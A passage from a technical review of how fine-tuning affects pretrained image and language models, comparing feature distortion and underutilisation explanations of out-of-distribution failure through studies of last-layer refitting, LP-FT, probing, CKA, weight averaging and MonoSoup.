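The failures a refit can detect depend on the data used for it. In the one-feature example, a head fitted only to the OOD input would be 1.414 and have no error there, but it would be wrong on the training input. Fitting to the target domain alone can therefore hide misalignment. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted their heads to the training and target domains together, so their result is stronger than success on the target domain alone would have been.

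### Evidence that fine-tuning loses information

A drop in decodability between the pretrained and the fine-tuned features would be direct evidence of loss. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, looked for one by fine-tuning a CLIP vision transformer on one image dataset and then fitting linear probes for others. Their measure is

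Δ = (probe accuracy with fine-tuned features) − (probe accuracy with pretrained features),

where each probe is trained and tested on a dataset that the fine-tuning did not use. A negative value means that the other task has become harder to solve from the network's features.

| Fine-tuned on | Average Δ on other datasets, ordinary fine-tuning | Average Δ on other datasets, LP-FT |
| --- | --- | --- |
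| SVHN (house numbers) | −11.1 points | −8.7 points |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −8.8 | −6.0 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | −5.9 | −0.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −5.7 | −3.8 |
| Stanford Cars | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | −0.9 |

Fine-tuning on each of the ten datasets in the main comparison produced an average loss, and the two digit datasets produced the largest losses. LP-FT reduced the loss every time but never eliminated it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the head started from CLIP's encodings of the class names, which already make a usable classifier, so a random head is not the only cause of damage.

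The same thing happened when Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned other pretrained networks on ImageNet and probed them on five unrelated datasets. Larger models lost less. CLIP lost an average of 3.0 points with the original transformer and 2.3 with a much larger one, and two other families of pretrained networks showed a similar difference.

These results show that fine-tuning can make pretrained information harder to decode, but not that this causes OOD failures. The probes tested other tasks, such as recognising textures after fine-tuning on house numbers, and a network may get worse at recognising textures without getting worse at reading house numbers in an unfamiliar style. For the original task, the relevant evidence would be a drop in the accuracy of target-fitted heads on a dataset such as Living-17. The closest result comes from the noisy version of Waterbirds, where fine-tuning lowered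 refitted accuracy by 5.5 points when a tenth of the labels were wrong.

A probe on the last layer may also overestimate how much the network as a whole has lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They fitted new classifiers to selected features from all the layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. Such an attribute counts as lost under the definition used here, which concerns the output of the feature extractor, but an engineer could still recover it from earlier layers without retraining the extractor.

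### The balance of the refitting data

Some studies found that refitting the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the new data were as unbalanced as the original training set. If refitting helps without rebalancing the data, it is unclear what the improvement shows about the features. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the effect in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

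Their initial hypothesis relied on neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge on the class average. On a skewed dataset, common examples dominate that average, so the original head might learn a biased boundary. The features of held-out images would not have collapsed, so refitting the head on them might give a fairer boundary, the one with the widest margin between the classes.

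Hill and colleagues measured the collapse with

NC₁ = tr(Σ_A Σ_R†) / C,

where Σ_A describes how features vary within classes, Σ_R describes how the class averages vary, † is the pseudo-inverse and C is the number of classes. Complete collapse would bring NC₁ to zero. It did not approach zero on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments or MultiNLI, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Nor did the refitted heads behave as the hypothesis required. After ten times the usual number of steps, they had still not converged to the widest-margin boundary, and a group's margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

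Hill and colleagues rejected the hypothesis and tested a simpler one. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of that of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the refit, while keeping the total amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out examples to the training data of the networks without a refit.

Refitting significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and lowered it when the held-out set was worse balanced. When both sets had the benchmark's usual proportions and no other correction was applied, refitting either made no clear difference or lowered accuracy on the worst group. The apparent gains from unbalanced data had other causes. On Waterbirds, researchers had usually taken the held-out images from the validation set, which is better balanced than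 the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had trained the original networks with a class-balancing method that lowers worst-group accuracy, so refitting had more room to improve it.

On balance, this supports the underutilisation account, which predicts that fresh data with the same correlation should produce the same kind of head. Hill and colleagues also found that networks refitted at a given group ratio had worst-group accuracy close to that of networks trained at that ratio from the start, most clearly on CivilComments. If training on skewed data had seriously damaged the core features, the refitted networks should have done worse. The agreement was weaker on CelebA, where the correlation between the two accuracies fell to 0.35 in one of the five conditions.

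The result limits what one can infer from a successful refit. The gain depends on how much better balanced the new data are as well as on how good the features are, so a 20-point gain does not mean that the original head failed to use features worth 20 points. The method also assumes that ordinary training learns both core and spurious features, and Hill and colleagues note that there is still no substantial theoretical explanation of why it does.

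### Skin lesions

Medical images are a harder test than birds on artificial backgrounds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing.

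| Group | Before refitting | After refitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the group that was originally worst rose from 64.4% to 85.8% after the refit. Benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, at 77.7%, so worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points.

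The original network was about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, which casts doubt on the claim that it treated a patch as strong evidence that a lesion was benign. Its main fault may have been a general tendency to predict "benign", since the training set contained more than seven benign images for every malignant one. Balancing the groups also balances the classes, which would raise accuracy on malignant lesions and lower it on benign ones, roughly as observed.

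After the refit, accuracy was higher for lesions with a patch than for those without, in both classes. A head that used patches only as a sign of benign lesions could not produce this pattern. The new head may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, because every pasted patch in the refitting data appeared with a malignant lesion.

Le and colleagues examined features with activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a feature responds to. Some features responded only to the patch and others only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. DFR kept some of these mixed features. A linear head can only change how much each feature counts, so it cannot keep a mixed feature's response to the lesion while removing its response to the patch.

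The evidence consists of selected examples, and Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate. They also found that DFR set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin images, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. The features with zero weights were not necessarily all spurious or irrelevant, because DFR's penalty pushes weights to zero and the validation set had only 240 images for estimating the weights.

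### Core and spurious features mixed before the last layer

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces such mixing to average pooling in convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each a grid of values for different parts of the image. Average pooling replaces each map with its mean, which becomes one of the features that the head receives. If the object and the spurious cue each fill half of a map, with values c and s, the feature is (c + s)/2. Any weight that the head gives this feature multiplies both c and s.

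To measure the mixing, Chew and Wang used Dominoes images with a digit on top and an object from CIFAR-10 below. They replaced one half of an image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. Their core effect percentage is the average over images of

E_core / (E_core + E_spurious),

where E_core is the change from replacing the object and E_spurious the change from replacing the digit. A value near 100% means that the output depends almost entirely on the object.

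| Method | Core effect on the prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Trained without a spurious correlation | 95.6% |
| ERM on correlated data | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0% |
| DFR with the last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% |
| Deep attention reweighting | 95.2% |

Most locations within a feature map depended almost entirely on either the object or the digit, whereas the pooled features depended on both. Deep attention reweighting keeps the convolutional layers frozen but replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module, trained with the new head on balanced data, sets the weights separately for each image, so it can reduce the digit's contribution before pooling mixes it with the object. Adding a layer to make the head more flexible helped much less.

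A linear head can sometimes recover the core signal c even when every feature mixes it with the spurious signal s. For example, if one feature is (c + s)/2 and another is (c − s)/2, their sum is c. The head fails when the features mix the two signals in similar proportions, or when it has too little data to find the right combination. The result for the predictions after DFR is therefore better evidence of a real limit than the mixing in individual features.

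Average pooling may also partly explain an earlier finding about Waterbirds, that a network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background. Because the head is linear, applying it to an average over locations gives the average of the scores at those locations. We should therefore expect such a network's scores to be approximately additive, and this does not imply that it has separate features for birds and backgrounds.

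The results of these experiments fall between the usual explanations. Information about the object survives in the network, as underutilisation requires, but the last linear layer cannot use it cleanly. The experiments use one dataset, in which the core and spurious features never overlap in the image. These conditions are the most favourable for an attention module. Texture and shape, for example, occupy the same locations, so selecting locations could not separate them.

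### How probes can overstate what a network has

A refitted head is a probe, a small classifier trained to decode something from a network's features. Its accuracy depends on its own training data as well as on those features. In DFR, the balanced images provide new information about which features are reliable, and the head can also learn distinctions from them that the original network never made. Fine-tuning an ImageNet network on the balanced Waterbirds images alone reached 89.3%, so a refitted accuracy of about 90% is not in itself evidence that the network learned anything about birds from the skewed data.

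With 2,048 features, a linear head can also fit any labels for 500 images, provided that no image's feature vector is a linear combination of the others, so success on the refitting data doesn't show that the features are still there. Accuracy on new images is more informative, but a new head can do well even with features learned for an unrelated task. In the Dominoes experiments, a new head distinguished coats from dresses about 92% of the time using features from networks trained only to tell 0 from 1.

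A more flexible probe reveals little about whether the features are still there. The pixels of an image already contain everything needed to recognise the bird, and a deep enough classifier with enough data could extract it. If the probe is itself a deep network, high accuracy may show only that the features still contain the image's information. Most researchers therefore use a linear probe, which tests whether information is in a form that the network's own head could use.

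DFR also rescales every feature to the same spread before fitting the head. If fine-tuning had shrunk a core feature and its noise to a hundredth of their former size, this rescaling would undo the shrinkage. The probe results would then show no loss, even though the feature had almost no influence on the fine-tuned network's predictions.

The best safeguard is to fit the same probe, with the same data and penalty, to baseline features from the pretrained network, a network with random weights, and a network trained only on the spurious cue. The important result is how much higher or lower the probe's accuracy is on the fine-tuned features than on these baselines.

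### How distances and similarity scores can mislead

Measuring the change in the features directly requires no new labels. Mukhoti and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods that moved the features a greater Euclidean distance also made other tasks harder to decode from them. When they added a penalty on that distance to LP-FT, the average accuracy lost on other tasks after fine-tuning on house numbers fell from 8.7 points to 0.3. They measured the distance across several layers, and found that preserving only the last layer's features was not effective. Distance can therefore be a useful warning sign, especially when it covers several layers.

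Features can move without losing any information, for example if fine-tuning doubles every feature's value. But a very small movement could make the feature vectors of polar bears and white foxes identical.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) removes some of these problems. It compares two sets of features for the same n images, and its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where each row of X and Y holds one image's features, with the mean of every feature subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 for identical representations and 0 for uncorrelated ones. Exchanging features, rotating them or doubling them all leaves it unchanged.

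However, CKA gives most weight to the features that vary most. Suppose a pretrained network has two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and fine-tuning erases the smaller one. Apart from a factor of n² that cancels, the numerator is 9² = 81 and the denominator is √(9² + 1²) × 9 ≈ 81.5, so CKA is 0.994. The representations look almost identical, even though any task that depended on the smaller feature has become impossible.

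CKA can also fall when no information has been lost. If both features start with a standard deviation of 1 and fine-tuning makes one of them ten times larger, CKA falls to (10² + 1²)/(√2 × √(100² + 1²)) ≈ 0.71. A new head can compensate by dividing that feature's weight by ten.

Both measures also depend on which images they are computed on. Features can stay nearly the same for black bears and sloth bears while those for polar bears change completely, so high similarity on ID images is not evidence that the features needed for OOD images are still there.

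## Does preserving the pretrained features prevent the failure?

If distortion causes the failure, methods that limit distortion should prevent it, and networks that keep more of their pretrained features should do better OOD. LP-FT seems to fit this prediction. On Living-17, it moved the features nearly 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and OOD accuracy rose. But a probed head points in a better direction than a random one, is usually larger, and leaves fewer errors for fine-tuning to correct. Any of these differences could explain why the features move less, and the smaller movement may not be what raises OOD accuracy.

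### How long to train the head

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, emphasise the errors that remain. For a network with a linear head V, one step of gradient descent changes the features of an input x by approximately

Δg(x) ≈ (γ/N) Σ K(x, xₙ) Vᵀ (eₙ − pₙ),

where γ is the learning rate and the sum runs over the N training examples. K(x, xₙ) measures how strongly an update made for example n affects the features of x. The last factor is the error on example n: eₙ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and pₙ is the list of predicted probabilities. Ren and colleagues call the average size of this error at the start of fine-tuning the initial energy.

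Suppose there are ten classes. A random head gives each class a probability of about 10%, so the size of the error is 0.95. A probed head that gives the correct class 95% and divides the rest equally has an error of 0.053, 18 times smaller. Ren and colleagues derived an upper limit on the average distance the features move, and this limit is proportional to the initial energy. They describe the limit as loose, and its derivation relies on approximations.

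On this account, an engineer can control how much the features change by choosing how long to train the head. Kumar and colleagues assumed that the pretrained features are nearly ideal, so their theory favours training the head fully. Ren and colleagues dropped that assumption. They trained the head for different lengths of time before full fine-tuning, up to 200 passes through the data, and chose the best length by validation accuracy.

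| Pretraining | New task | No probing | 200 passes | Best length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, without labels | Flowers | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet, with labels | CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with labels | Flowers | 60.7% | 44.0% | 63.7% |

An intermediate length was best in all three cases, though the length hardly mattered on CIFAR-100. These are ID accuracies, so they show that some change in the features helps on the new task, but not whether the same amount is best OOD.

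The last row also raises a problem for the energy account. Features learned from CIFAR-10 were so unsuitable for flowers that the probed head classified only 7% of the training images correctly. This left plenty of energy for fine-tuning, yet long probing lowered the final accuracy by 17 points, so something else about the probed head must have caused the drop.

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy depends on more than how far the features move. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet images for STL, and used label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 100% with a slightly lower one, to leave some error after probing. Smoothing the labels only during probing raised the average squared distance that features moved from 6.7 to 9.3, and raised accuracy from 97.6% to 97.9%. Smoothing them only during fine-tuning raised the distance to 13.9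 but lowered accuracy to 97.0%. They attribute this drop to the leftover error pushing the features in the wrong direction. The differences in accuracy are small, and the accuracies are again ID.

Swapping heads between fine-tuned networks shows distortion more directly. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a small handwritten-digit network seven times, each time after a different amount of probing, and then paired every feature extractor with every head. Extractors fine-tuned after little or no probing worked badly with heads from the other runs, but after longer probing the extractors and heads were almost interchangeable. So after a short probe, fine-tuning can change the features enough that an old head no longer works well with them, although a new head might.

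### The size of the head

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, argue that the size of the probed head matters as well as its accuracy. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which approximates training by assuming that a network's outputs and features respond linearly to small changes in its weights.

In this approximation, the head V appears once in the change to the features, as in the formula above, but twice in the resulting change to the scores, because the head also converts the new features into scores. If the head is ten times larger, a step moves the features ten times as far and the scores a hundred times as far. The features therefore need to move only a tenth as far to produce a given change in the scores.

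Tomihari and Sato tested this on the language model RoBERTa. In one task, RTE, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another. Probing increased the size of the head from 0.78 to 31.0, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78. They attribute the growth to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified examples rise. During probing, only the head can raise those scores. RoBERTa's feature vectors for different examples were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.996, so the head probably needed large weights to tell them apart.

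Head size and head accuracy normally rise together during probing, so Tomihari and Sato separated them by rescaling the head just before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the features, whether the head was random or probed. At the same size, a probed head led to smaller changes than a random one, especially when both heads were large. Head size and accuracy therefore both limit how much the features change. These measurements on OOD sentences from a sentiment dataset are of features, not accuracy, so they do not show that enlarging a random head would make the network more robust.

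A large head can also make a network overconfident. On RTE, LP-FT and ordinary fine-tuning had similar average gaps between predicted and actual probabilities (21.7 and 21.2 points), but LP-FT's largest gap was wider (64.0 points compared with 53.1). Dividing all the scores by a constant, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged, reduced LP-FT's average gap to 5.5 points and its largest to 13.9.

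The analysis covers a single pass through the training data and may not describe longer training well. Like Ren and colleagues' account, it explains why LP-FT preserves features, and it is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' claim that LP-FT helps because it preserves them. Testing that claim requires methods that preserve features in other ways.

### When fine-tuning has to add a feature

Boursier and Flammarion compared several such methods in September 2026, in experiments that accompany their theory. Their network has one hidden layer of 21 ReLU units and takes 500 random numbers as input. Twenty units start with exactly the right weights, as if pretrained. The last unit starts near zero and has to learn a new feature from 4,000 examples.

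Boursier and Flammarion measure distortion by freezing the fine-tuned features, fitting a new linear head to data from the pretraining task, and recording the remaining mean squared error. An error of zero means that the features still support a perfect solution to the pretraining task. Because the new head corrects everything a linear head can, the remaining error measures what this report calls feature loss. It would not detect milder distortion, in which the old head fails but a new one succeeds.

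By this measure, LP-FT only delayed the damage. Its test error was lowest after about 160 passes through the data, before the network had properly learned the new feature. By 5,000 passes, the network had partly learned it, but the old features were about as distorted as after full fine-tuning and the test error had risen. Linear probing had given the old features the wrong weights, and when fine-tuning corrected those weights, it changed the features too.

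The old units rotated by only about 4 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.997 to their original directions), but this was enough to do harm. Cosine similarity alone would have suggested that the features were intact.

Two other methods learned the new feature and kept the old ones:

- Two-timescale fine-tuning is the remedy from their theory, in which the head learns much faster than the features. Here its learning rate was 1,000 times higher.
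- L2-SP adds a penalty, λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ(0)‖², on the distance between the weights and their pretrained values. Boursier and Flammarion applied it only to the hidden layer. The new unit starts near zero, so it can turn in any direction at little cost, and the head can then amplify it. Penalising the head as well made the results substantially worse.

Both methods needed many more passes than LP-FT took to reach its best performance. Every method except linear probing eventually fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the differences in test error came from which solution each method found.

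The ranking may not hold for real networks. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found the opposite order, with LP-FT ahead of both a head that learned ten times faster and a penalty on moving the weights. However, a factor of ten is far below 1,000, and Living-17 may not require new features, because its images come from the network's pretraining dataset. The toy model is more relevant to tasks where the pretrained features are incomplete.

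This setting also favours preservation, since the old features are perfect and the new task needs all of them. Boursier and Flammarion relaxed this by actually pretraining a 100-unit network, then fine-tuning it on a task that used only half of the old features and one new one. Two-timescale fine-tuning and L2-SP still did best, but LP-FT now distorted the features less than full fine-tuning. The theory and these experiments both cover only ID test data, so any OOD benefit is an extrapolation.

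### Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights

An engineer can also try to recover pretrained features after fine-tuning has finished. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this by averaging two networks weight by weight. It was designed for CLIP, which can classify images without any fine-tuning by comparing them with the encoded names of the classes. This is called zero-shot classification. If θ₀ is the list of all the weights of the zero-shot network and θ₁ the list after fine-tuning, WiSE-FT uses

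θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁,

with λ between 0 and 1. The average works because networks fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to be connected by a path along which the loss stays low. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights would usually produce a useless one.

In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) compared WiSE-FT with their own method, MonoSoup, on a CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet. The OOD figures are averages over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

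| Network | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.3% | 48.5% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 78.1% | 46.7% |
| WiSE-FT | 78.8% | 52.5% |
| MonoSoup | 78.9% | 53.1% |
| Average of 48 fine-tuned networks | 79.7% | 52.0% |

Fine-tuning raised ID accuracy by almost 15 points and lowered OOD accuracy by about 2 points. WiSE-FT raised ID accuracy slightly more and raised OOD accuracy by almost 6 points. A second fine-tuned network gave nearly identical results. In a companion comparison, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues chose λ by OOD accuracy, and if they did the same here, the WiSE-FT figure is somewhat inflated.

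The averaged network is also 4 points more accurate OOD than zero-shot CLIP, which uses the pretrained features unchanged. Going back to those features therefore cannot by itself explain the averaged network's accuracy. Fine-tuning must have contributed something useful for the OOD images too.

### MonoSoup

MonoSoup edits a single fine-tuned network and needs no data. For each layer, it takes the change in weights, ΔW = W₁ − W₀, and uses a singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple changes, ordered from largest to smallest. It then divides the sum into a part with the large changes and a part with the small ones, and rescales each:

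W = W₀ + λ_high ΔW_high + λ_low ΔW_low,

λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ) cos α and λ_high = 1 − λ_low.

Here cos² α is the share of the total squared size of ΔW in the small changes, and ρ is the squared ratio of the largest small change to the largest change overall. MonoSoup therefore keeps more of the small changes when fine-tuning has spread its effect over many directions.

MonoSoup's two coefficients add up to 1, so it always moves the network back towards its pretrained weights, as WiSE-FT does. One version puts 80% of the squared size of the change into the large part, which makes cos α about √0.2 ≈ 0.45. If ρ is close to zero, the coefficients are then 0.45 and 0.55, which is almost the same as halving the whole change, or WiSE-FT with λ = 0.5. This similarity may explain why MonoSoup's advantage over WiSE-FT is small, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that MonoSoup scales different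 layers differently.

They also applied it to 70 CLIP networks that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. These networks all began fine-tuning from a probed head, so they are examples of LP-FT. The probed network had an OOD accuracy of 46.2%. After fine-tuning, the best of the 70 had 50.7% and the worst had 36.7%. A probed head evidently does not guarantee robustness, because the other training settings can change OOD accuracy by 14 points.

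| Fine-tuned network | OOD accuracy before | After WiSE-FT | After MonoSoup (80% version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best OOD | 50.7% | 51.5% | 51.6% |
| Worst OOD | 36.7% | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| Best ID | 48.0% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Worst ID | 38.6% | 45.8% | 46.5% |

Both methods helped most where fine-tuning had done the most damage. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used CKA to compare the edited networks' features with the pretrained network's on ImageNet-A. In the network with the worst OOD accuracy, similarity to the pretrained network fell from about 0.97 in the early layers to 0.67 in the last layer. The network with the best OOD accuracy had a last-layer similarity of 0.92. MonoSoup raised the worst network's last-layer similarity to 0.71.

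The distortion account predicts this pattern, in which the more distorted network does worse and the repair moves its features back. But the evidence comes from only two networks, and MonoSoup recovered most of the accuracy that the fine-tuned network had lost relative to the probed one while closing only about an eighth of the gap in similarity between the fine-tuned and pretrained features. CKA can miss changes in features that vary little, so this mismatch does not refute the account, but it leaves room for another explanation.

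### Restored features or a better mixture

Averaging weights can improve OOD accuracy without changing any features, as the earlier example of underutilisation shows. It had a noisy core feature c and a spurious feature s that was right 95% of the time in training but only 80% of the time in the OOD test. Suppose the zero-shot head uses only c, with a weight of 0.5, and fine-tuning changes only the head, giving it weights of 0.16 on c and 0.76 on s. WiSE-FT with λ = 0.5 then gives weights of 0.33 and 0.38.

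| Head | Weight on c | Weight on s | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 0.50 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.16 | 0.76 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Average of the two | 0.33 | 0.38 | 95.7% | 87.6% |

The averaged head does better than the fine-tuned head ID and better than both heads OOD, as WiSE-FT did with CLIP. The fine-tuned head's predictions nearly always match s, and the zero-shot head doesn't use s. In the averaged head, a strong core signal can outweigh s when the two conflict. No features were distorted, so the improvement can't come from restoring them.

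In real networks, WiSE-FT also averages the feature extractor, and both processes may contribute. An experiment by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also suggests that more preservation is not always better. They deleted the small changes from ΔW and kept the large ones, which brings the weights closer to their pretrained values. Both ID and OOD accuracy fell, even when they kept 95% of ΔW's squared size. Some of what fine-tuning adds is therefore useful OOD, and discarding it to preserve the pretrained network can do harm. When they kept only the small changes, the features stayed closest to the pretrained ones and OOD accuracy improved, but ID accuracy fell.

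Refitting the head could distinguish between the two explanations. If averaging restores lost features, a head fitted to labelled OOD images should do better on the averaged extractor than on the fine-tuned one. If averaging only produces a better mixture, the two refitted heads should do equally well.

MonoSoup also helps when fine-tuning has not reduced OOD accuracy. A ConvNeXt pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet improved from 52.9% to 55.9% OOD when fine-tuned on the standard version, and MonoSoup raised this to 56.7%. Since fine-tuning had already improved OOD accuracy, the further gain is unlikely to come from repairing damage.

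### Preserved features and simplicity bias

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) examined both explanations in the same experiments in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. They first repeated the comparison of linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT on CIFAR-10, DomainNet and Living-17, using CKA to measure how similar the features remained to the pretrained ones. The networks were ResNet-50s, pretrained with CLIP for DomainNet and with MoCo-v2 for the other two datasets.

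| Dataset | OOD accuracy, linear probing | OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning | OOD accuracy, LP-FT | CKA, full fine-tuning | CKA, LP-FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet | 80.1% | 45.2% | 79.9% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | 81.2% | 71.7% | 82.6% | 0.78 | 0.99 |

LP-FT preserved the features better on all three datasets, but it beat full fine-tuning OOD on only two. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning was slightly ahead on the OOD tests and clearly ahead on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions (74.3% against 69.2%). On DomainNet and Living-17, LP-FT did well by staying very close to the probed network, which required very low learning rates. The probed head therefore largely limited its performance, so Trivedi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in that head.

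They built a ten-class version of Dominoes to test this. Each image combines a CIFAR-10 photograph, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit that matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The hardest test replaces the CIFAR-10 photographs with ones from STL and pairs them with random digits, so a network has to recognise unfamiliar photographs and ignore the digits.

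| Method | Digit matches in 95% | Digit matches in 99% | Digit matches in 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from random weights | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |

(A chart in the same paper gives 55.2% instead of 36.3% for full fine-tuning at 99%.)

Full fine-tuning relied heavily on the digits. Linear probing and LP-FT did much better, which supports preserving features, but they also relied on the digits. Linear probing scored between 91.6% and 95.1% when the STL photographs had matching digits, 12 to 18 points higher than with random digits. Its features were frozen, so this gap came from a head that gave the digits too much weight or from pretrained features that mixed the two halves of the image, not from distortion.

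The second stage of LP-FT helped most when the correlation was weakest, scoring 5 points higher than linear probing alone. At correlations of 99% and 100%, it lowered the score by 0.5 and 1.5 points. Changing the features helped when enough training images contradicted the digits, and was slightly harmful otherwise.

Trivedi and colleagues then changed only the probing stage. This is cheap, since the feature extractor stays frozen, and it may be more effective than intervening later. The head's weights multiply the error that reaches the features during fine-tuning, so a feature that the probed head ignores receives little or no gradient. They tried three modifications:

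- Virtual adversarial training looks for a small change to the feature vector that alters the prediction as much as possible, and penalises the head for being sensitive to it.
- Uncertainty-driven perturbations train the head on feature vectors altered so as to make its predictions as uncertain as possible.
- A soup of sparse heads trains several heads together, each with few non-zero weights, and averages them. The aim is to combine different decision rules, so that the result does not depend on one set of simple features.

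| Probing stage before fine-tuning | Digit matches in 95% | Digit matches in 99% | Digit matches in 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 86.1% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| Uncertainty-driven perturbations | 86.0% | 80.3% | 78.3% |
| Soup of sparse heads | 86.7% | 82.9% | 82.4% |

The soup helped most. Its advantage grew with the strength of the correlation, reaching almost 7 points when no training image contradicted the digits. At that level it also beat ordinary linear probing by 5 points. The pretrained features therefore contained information about the photographs that an ordinary probe did not use well, as the underutilisation account predicts. Virtual adversarial training made little difference at the two higher levels.

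On the real datasets, the modifications hardly changed the features' similarity to the pretrained ones (CKA), except on DomainNet, where uncertainty-driven perturbations raised it from 0.92 to 0.97 without improving OOD accuracy. On CIFAR-10, all three modifications left the CKA at about 0.78 but raised OOD accuracy from 86.8% to between 88.5% and 89.0%. Networks with equally well-preserved features can thus differ in robustness because they started fine-tuning from different heads. But on DomainNet and Living-17, no modification improved OOD accuracy by more than about 0.2 points, and the soup lowered it by 1 point on Living-17. Simplicity bias was probably not the main obstacle on these two datasets, since their test images differ from the training images in style or subtype and contain no planted cue for the head to rely on.

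## Which kinds of shift produce which failure

In Trivedi and colleagues' experiments, improving the probed head helped when a digit predicted the label, but not when the test images showed new styles or subtypes. Distortion and underutilisation may therefore each explain failures under a different kind of shift. The choice of benchmarks is compatible with this, since Kumar and colleagues mostly used out-of-support shifts (new styles, places and subtypes), while Kirichenko and colleagues mostly used in-support ones (known groups in new proportions).

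If the proposal is right, preserving the pretrained features should help when the test data contain new kinds of input, and do little when they contain the same kinds in different proportions.

### What the starting weights can change

The main evidence comes from Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. Their argument begins with logistic regression, where the weights w minimise

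L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w · xᵢ)).

The gradient is −Σ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ w · xᵢ)), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Gradient descent therefore changes w only within S, the span of the training inputs, and the component of w perpendicular to S keeps its initial value. Within S the loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has at most one minimum. If there is one, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from any starting point. The final weights are

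ŵ = w_S + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to S),

where w_S depends only on the training data. Pretraining can affect predictions only through the second term, which makes no difference to inputs inside S.

In the earlier example of underutilisation, which illustrates this, logistic regression gave a weight of 2.00 to a noisy core feature c and 2.94 to a spurious feature s that agreed with the label 95% of the time. Suppose we add a third feature t, which is zero in all the training data. In both tests below, s agrees with the label only half the time. The feature t is still zero in the in-support test and equals the label in the out-of-support test.

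| Starting weights on c, s and t | Final weights | In-support accuracy | Out-of-support accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 2.00, 2.94, 0 | 66% | 66% |
| 2, 0, 3 (pretrained) | 2.00, 2.94, 3 | 66% | 92% |

The pretrained classifier started with no weight on the spurious feature, but further training raised that weight to 2.94. The classifier retained only what it had learned about t during pretraining.

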